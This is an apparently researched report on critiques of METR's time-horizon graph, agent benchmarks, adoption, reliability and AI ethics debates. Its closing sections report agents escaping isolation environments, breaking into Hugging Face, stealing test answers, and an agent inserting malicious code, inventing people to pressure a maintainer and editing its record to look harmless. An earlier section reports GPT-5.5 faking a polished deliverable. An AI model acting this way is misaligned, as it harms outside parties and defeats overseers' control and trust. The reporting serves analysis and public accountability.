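Witkin is the harshest critic of the human completion times, and in *Against the METR graph* he considers the graph beyond repair. METR recruited the baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original graph used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that anyone who did not expect to be the fastest could earn more by working slowly.

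Paying baseliners by the hour was a mistake, but probably not a large one. The fastest baseliner on a task earned a bonus equal to an hour's pay for every hour the task took on average, and working slowly earns nothing extra if another paid task is waiting.

Witkin's strongest evidence comes from METR's own paper. METR had baseliners and its own engineers solve problems in METR's codebase, and the engineers, who maintain that code, were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that counts as four hours on the graph could therefore take someone who knows the project 13 to 48 minutes.

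METR accepts that its task times are probably too long for an expert who knows the work. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. This is a fair way to compare skill, because the agent also starts out knowing nothing about the project, but it is the wrong comparison for an employer who wants to know whether an agent can replace its current programmers.

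Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error would be more serious, because every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ.

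Some timing choices make models look worse. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. METR explains in a January 2026 note on limitations that human baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons.

### Tidy tasks with public answers

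METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In its original paper, as Witkin quotes it, METR acknowledges that a program can grade every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize a single mistake. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", the extent to which they share the complications of real work. No model then available solved more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The result is now too old to be much evidence about current agents, since the best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour.

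METR's January note limits what the graph covers more than some critics do. It reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also cites OpenAI's finding that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. The note's author does not know why, but price ought to be a decent guide to working hours, so human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for some kinds of software work.

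One possible explanation is that other features of a task matter as much as its length. Based on a reading of agents' transcripts, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests that models do best on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can make a series of small, measurable improvements.

Contamination could also inflate the horizons. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of the graph's tasks, have public solutions. In its March note, METR counts 34 tasks with public instructions and solutions in the newer suite of 228, including 28 of the 157 from HCAST. When METR left out all 34, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

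Nearly all of that drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of work. Even if that is right, the result is fragile, because removing a handful of tasks lowers it by 40%.

In a critique that The Decoder also links to, Shashwat Goel counted only 14 tasks in METR's test that were between one and four hours long. The leading models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. With so few tasks there, solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Goel added that a company could train on similar tasks, since METR had published their topics. The Decoder wrongly implies that the whole test has 14 samples.

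METR has not disputed the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the new time-horizon estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* still said that the tasks driving the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that METR needed longer ones.

### How precise is one point?

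METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if the test includes tasks that the model usually fails. As models improved, such tasks ran out. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

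The intervals are wide enough to contain the estimates from most modelling choices, but those choices can still produce odd results. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve for a strong agent gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting the curve to them flattens all of it. A flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon and, for a strong model, a longer 50% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and in some cases doubled the 80% horizons.

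METR had also made a plain mistake in fitting its curves. It used regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

The tasks with the longest recorded times are also likely to include many whose times are too high by chance, because the measurements are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single baseliner attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

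### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

METR's main defence is that the slope of the trend matters more than any single horizon, and that errors in the levels don't change the slope. The second claim is true if every horizon is off by the same factor. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the line would move up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. But a prediction of when agents will reach a certain horizon would still be off by 3.3 doublings, which is almost two years if the horizon doubles every seven months.

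Witkin replies that the errors grow with task length. Knowing a codebase saves little time on a one-minute task but might save most of a day on a ten-hour one. If so, METR has inflated its time estimates more for long tasks than for short ones, and the graph's line is too steep.

Overestimating the horizons of recent models would make the doubling time look shorter than it is. Lee gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of four minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling about every 4.7 months. If the four minutes is right but the 12 hours is five times too long, the increase is 36-fold and the doubling time is about 6.8 months.

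METR argues in its January note that even an error of this kind would not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. A fivefold error would lengthen the doubling time by about a fifth over that whole range, but by almost half over the shorter period since GPT-4. METR's defence is therefore stronger for the long-run trend than for the recent acceleration. Tom Cunningham of METR has also raised this problem, noting that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their length could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

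Other errors would instead make progress look slower than it was. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured times for short tasks more than for long ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may also have taken on the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR.

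| Source of error | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Baseliners slower than experts by the same factor on every task | All too long | None |
| Baseliners slower than experts mainly on long tasks | Recent models' too long | Too steep |
| Chance errors in the longest tasks' times | Recent models' too long | Too steep |
| Newer models memorising more public solutions | Recent models' too long | Too steep |
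| Regularization mistake, now corrected | Recent models' up to 20% lower once fixed | Slightly too steep |
| Time spent reading instructions on short tasks | Older models' too long | Too shallow |
| Stronger baseliners on harder tasks | Recent models' too short | Too shallow |

These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured all of them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler could test. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and found that horizons doubled about every five months. Its horizons were three to six times as long as METR's, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, but they grew at roughly the same pace. Finding a similar pace on a different set of tasks is good evidence for METR's claim.

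The line may also bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

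According to Lee's figures, leading models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 with a horizon of 40 minutes, so the graph probably exaggerates progress in those two years. The bend does not explain the rapid growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty again rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

### The November 2026 update

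METR published a new version of the measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds that these abilities have also become more difficult to measure. The update added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment.

The time horizon has continued to grow exponentially on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold each year.

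METR's original graph showed a long-run doubling time of about seven months, with a faster pace only in models from 2024 onwards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) instead says that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, which would mean that little has changed. The difference between 3.6 and four months is too small to show a further acceleration, since changes in the analysis alone can move the doubling time by nearly that much.

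The new tasks deal with the shortage of hard problems but make the timing harder to check. Newsroom America describes the times humans would need for them as estimates, and few people would want to spend weeks on a test task so that METR could time them. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors in these estimates. But if METR's experts consistently overestimate how long a week-long project takes, averaging will not help, and the error will change the slope of the newest part of the line.

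Models did much worse at work that needs judgment. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America connects this to training. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

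Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of *AI Agents That Matter*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results. The results support the complaint that a time horizon measured on checkable tasks does not carry over to other work. They don't show that judgment is improving slowly. METR would need to repeat the tests on several generations of models to measure the rate of improvement, and the score of zero useful evaluations is only a baseline.

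### What can the trend predict?

The trend has so far predicted later time-horizon measurements well. METR originally projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the best models are now at about 40 hours, they are two doublings away. They would get there by the middle of 2027 at the recent pace, or by early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Anyone who dismissed the graph in 2025 because of its flawed baselines would have missed a real and rapid improvement, so Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph is too strong.

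The objections still matter for anyone who treats the horizon as a measure of work. If the recent horizons are 5 to 18 times too long by the standard of someone who knows the project, agents will be able to do tasks that take that person a working month 8 to 15 months later than the graph implies, assuming a steady doubling time of 3.6 months. It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. METR points out in its January note that none of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so the test cannot show whether an agent with such a horizon could work alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

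Time horizons are also hard to measure at high reliability. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the formula gives a 98% horizon of 22 seconds, but that number can't be taken literally because the curve fits badly at the extremes. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, and almost no grading errors. The current suite has fewer than 300 tasks in total.

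Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that agents take over. People still have to write instructions, wait for results and check them, and a more capable agent may fail in ways that take longer to sort out. To work out how much agents speed up a project, METR would need records of the time people spend on these steps.

Evidence from inside companies bears more directly on this question but also has gaps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents had a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that extrapolations of the graph greatly overstate what agents can do at work. METR has studied the speed-up at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most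 important evidence.

Forecasts of more distant events depend heavily on assumptions that can't be tested with the graph. An AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so at some point the doublings should start to come faster. The January note looked at a model from the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027) that uses the horizon to predict when AI will fully automate coding. Changing only the assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

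## Were the abilities of agents overstated?

Sceptics have called agents overhyped since the first products appeared, but they have meant at least four different things. In 2024, programmers complained that companies' product demonstrations were misleading. By late 2025, the usual complaint was that high benchmark scores did not translate into success at paid work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in April 2025 that society would absorb AI slowly however capable it became. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was still arguing in May 2026 that agents were too unreliable to justify the excitement.

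The complaints that demonstrations were misleading, that agents perform poorly, and that few people use them each need their own evidence. A company can stage a misleading demonstration of a product that works well two years later, and a good agent can go unused.

### Misleading demonstrations

In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the video the following month and found that the client had asked for instructions on running a road-damage detection model on a cloud server, but Devin ran the model itself and wrote a report. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in files it had created. In January 2025, researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI reported that over a month of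 use, Devin had succeeded at three of their 20 tasks and failed at 14, with unclear results on the other three.

One product is weak evidence about an industry, but any company can choose the task for a demo video and publish only the run that worked. An agent that succeeds 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A polished deliverable can also hide a failure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture job requiring a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 faked a good-looking picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a client would discover only by opening the file.

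The complaint that agents' abilities were overstated was fair in 2024. It matters less now because buyers can try the products themselves. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who says access to GPT-6.2 Astra costs $20 a month.

### From test scores to paid work

The best early evidence that test scores did not carry over to real work came from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

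The trial showed that early-2025 AI coding tools slowed down experts in code they already knew, though people often cited it as proof that such tools don't work at all. Its most lasting result may be that the programmers mistakenly believed the tools had sped them up, because much of the evidence that agents are useful consists of users' opinions.

In METR's follow-up, which used newer tools, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured their output. METR now considers this trial design unreliable.

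The 2025 finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date, but no reliable estimate has replaced it. Programmers' unwillingness to work without AI, even in a study, suggests that the tools had become useful, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the programmers whom AI slowed down in the earlier study also thought they were working faster.

Sceptics found a more striking number in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 freelance projects, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, in 23 fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

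At the benchmark's launch in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% (six projects). United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that agents fail at 97% of real remote work. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had measured 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. More recent models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, were released too late to be included.

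Part of the rise came from a better setup. The newer models ran in the strongest commercial scaffolds, where a second agent criticised each piece of work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. These differences make it hard to tell how fast the models themselves improved, but the results still count against the claim that agents can't do such work.

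Whether they can do it profitably is less clear. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. If Fable 5 spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in model fees. Actual spending was lower, because the evaluators set the cap so that most projects would finish without reaching it. But the client would still need skilled people to find the good projects among the bad ones. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

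The index also shows that time horizons are a poor guide to other kinds of work. An agent's chance of success did not fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A week-long horizon on software tasks is therefore almost no help in predicting whether an agent can complete a week-long freelance design project.

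Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as their scores on the index rise, although its projects, like most benchmark tasks, are more self-contained than a whole job. The index can also understate how useful agents are, since a draft that saves a designer a day of work counts as a failure if it falls short of professional quality.

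AI progress seems to extend beyond a few favourable fields. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. They chose only tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result doesn't extend to the rest of a job.

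There is still a gap between test scores and paid work. But the 97% failure rate was out of date within eight months, and it was wrong to treat it as a lasting limit.

### What happens inside the laboratories

AI companies' staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone, and in autumn 2026 two companies published data on how well the agents perform. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on its research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

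These averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same OpenAI report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The two statements are compatible, since interns also need help, but "automated" suggests more independence than the data show.

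OpenAI's staff clearly find agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day in October, which would be about $600,000 over a working year, though the researchers don't pay for it themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal survey would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. After METR's first trial, such answers can't be taken as proof of a speed-up.

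People still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is more cautious about the company's own work. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents are automating some parts of it, with people still involved. Agents could make individual tasks much faster without speeding up a whole project much, because the slowest remaining step sets the pace.

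### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam questioned the idea of runaway self-improvement. In November, Naam used the new company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work.

Naam compares estimates of the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools. Naam then uses a rule of thumb to convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises its results on many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. The resulting horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The time horizon in the original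 AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Much of the gap comes from different ways of counting hours. METR's times are for a capable outsider, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such an expert, dividing by ten reduces the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. With a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, that is six or seven months of progress. Even the full factor of 33 is only five doublings, so a constant gap of that size would delay the forecasts by a year and a half without refuting them.

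Naam's argument therefore also depends on the gap growing. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published success rates make this plausible, but they also show that the result depends heavily on using an 80% threshold. The table uses METR's curve, fitted to the two rates for each month, and treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

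| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These results are rough because they come from fitting a curve to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the range of the data. Still, they suggest that agents got much better at hard tasks while continuing to fail some easy ones. A researcher who can quickly check the work and throw away failures gains a lot from this improvement, but someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised gains much less.

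The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated also changed, and OpenAI warns that this may account for some of the improvement. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers learned to hand over the work that agents do well, but understate it if growing trust led them to hand over harder work. OpenAI reported in September that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which suggests that the figures understate progress, but nobody has measured the net effect.

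Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's main chart as a reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks. Zvi took the opposing view in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, published days before Naam's essay. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and describes forecasters shortening their timelines after METR studied research inside Anthropic and attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI. METR's finding partly answers Naam, because it concerns the speed of research itself and does not depend on converting benchmark scores into hours. Naam's essay addresses this argument by citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

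Naam is right that a time horizon should not be read as the length of the real tasks an agent can handle alone. His evidence on future growth is weaker because it relies on a few months of data from one company and on a success rate that favors his argument.

### Will the economy adopt agents slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the most careful argument for a slow transition. By "normal" they mean like electricity, so they do expect AI to transform the economy. They distinguish four processes: advances in AI methods that make new abilities possible, the development of products that use those methods, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that follow. Each moves at its own pace, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the others.

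Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came around 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. They expect even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases.

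They also distrust adoption figures that count anyone who has tried a product. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same caution applies to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which says generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure covers chatbots as well as agents and includes casual uses, such as asking for a recipe, so it doesn't show how much workplaces have changed.

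One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that rapid growth in capability points to a much earlier upheaval than they expect. Hanania attributes this argument to a critic writing as Mouthy Infidel, who extrapolates from METR's graph and similar measures. By itself, the argument does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that capability and economic change move at different speeds.

The objection becomes stronger if capable agents make adoption easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted "drop-in remote workers", agents that would join a company much as a new employee does. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an agent that can read a company's documents and use its existing software might need few changes. Agents that still need constant supervision don't fit that description, but the electricity analogy will get weaker as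 agents improve.

The essay's argument is harder to apply to AI companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that 98% of OpenAI's staff use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* says that Codex has accounted for most AI use in its legal, finance and recruiting departments since around April 2026, and that these departments switched later but faster than others. The Next Web points out that all these figures come from the company that sells the product. OpenAI is also among the easiest workplaces in which to adopt agents, since its staff don't need to convince a purchasing department.

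OpenAI is a poor guide to ordinary companies, but it is the right company to look at if the worry is AI speeding up its own development. If agents automated AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not hold them back. Criminals don't need to wait for institutions to adapt either. Slow adoption is therefore much more reassuring about unemployment than about loss of control or misuse.

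Capability alone doesn't seem to be enough to get AI adopted. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argues that a new autonomy record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over work. *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (One Useful Thing) expects the gap between AI's capability and its adoption to widen as long as AI improves exponentially while institutions change at human speed.

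Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption has proved wrong for individual users and AI companies. It still stands for the economy as a whole, mostly because it covers decades and their essay is only 20 months old.

### Will agents stay unreliable?

After METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours, Marcus questioned its reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that the figure refers to a 50% success rate on software tasks, which gives users no information about whether they can depend on the system. He added that much of the recent progress had probably come from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than from larger language models. Because an agent consists of a model and its tools, this second point is relevant to how AI should be built but is no reason to lower estimates of what agents can do.

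In mathematics, an unreliable system can still do extraordinary work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 6.5% of its answers were useful, so a mathematician would have had to read about 15 to find a useful one. Less than a year later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

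With a checker like that, how often an agent fails hardly matters, as long as someone can pay for the attempts. Programmers have a weaker version of this advantage because they can run tests. This helps explain why agents can write most of the code at leading laboratories and complete software tasks that take people days, yet still succeed on less than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Most office work has no such checker. A manager who asks for a market analysis has to read it and may miss an error.

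Zvi says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but still struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. That is one commentator's summary of users' reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said the company has more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

AI systems now prove famous conjectures, so the sceptics' 2023 view that language models would have only a modest impact is no longer reasonable. Marcus's narrower complaint still holds. Agents fail too often to be left alone for long on work that can't be checked easily, and based on OpenAI's figures, their reliability seems to be improving much more slowly than their ability to solve hard problems.

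## What do AI ethics researchers say that agent-centered risk talk leaves out?

Most objections from AI ethics researchers would hold no matter how capable agents became. These researchers argue that calling software an agent helps its makers escape blame, that tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) miss harms that arise among users, workers and institutions, and that talk of future autonomous systems draws attention away from people AI already harms. The argument about blame had an unusually direct test in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful or unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

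### Who is to blame when an agent "goes rogue"?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to blaming the agents for recklessness. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she starts from the premise that software has no purposes beyond the specifications, incentives and tests its developers chose. On this view, an agent that deceives people is evidence about the developer's precautions, not evidence that the software has a will of its own.

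Dignum adds that wording affects which remedies people seek. Those who think the model "chose" to attack will look to alignment research for a technical fix, while those who think the company failed will ask for compulsory testing before release, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* takes a similar view, arguing that agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection. An essay on AIhub argues that people mistake a system's ability to run without help for moral autonomy, and that this confusion lets companies deflect responsibility. It adds that much of the supposed autonomy depends on hidden human labour.

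The case for holding companies responsible doesn't really need a theory of agency. Employers are often liable for their employees' misconduct, even though employees have intentions of their own, and dog owners are often liable for bites. Saying that an agent did something therefore doesn't logically excuse anyone, so the objection to the phrase "going rogue" must be about how people react to it.

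In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) argues that the public will hold companies less responsible if it believes agents act on their own. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, who describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each blame someone else. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like descriptions of AI, finds that such descriptions can obscure the human decisions behind a system, but calls for more research on whether they also shift attention from present risks to speculative ones.

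In 2026, many people blamed the companies despite the headlines about rogue agents. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar demanded Anthropic's rules for reporting incidents. The nonprofit is an AI safety group, which suggests that people can fear autonomous agents and still want companies held to account.

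Wording probably matters more in law than in headlines. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points out that saying in a statute that AI "makes" a decision blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. A rule that "AI verifies identity" leaves unclear who must check the error rate. Brookings argues that the law should name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match.

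### Misconduct or negligence?

METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that over several months, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped environments meant to isolate them, using at least one previously unknown software flaw. The agents then found a way to communicate, took on different roles and passed information to later agents. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended.

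The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames all this on negligence. He argues that the language model choosing an agent's next step produces plausible text, and that stealing the answers to a hacking test is a plausible plan, although a junior engineer would understand that it defeats the purpose. OpenAI reportedly left the system running for days without checking on it. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, and says nobody would complain that the dog had gone rogue if it jumped the fence and damaged cars.

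Newport also says that other powerful AI systems never behave like this, and gives examples such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. That comparison is weak because AlphaFold can only output protein structures and Cicero can only play and negotiate, so neither had the chance to break into anything.

AISI's incident gives better evidence because AISI tested seven models and published its own mistakes. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make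 it look harmless.

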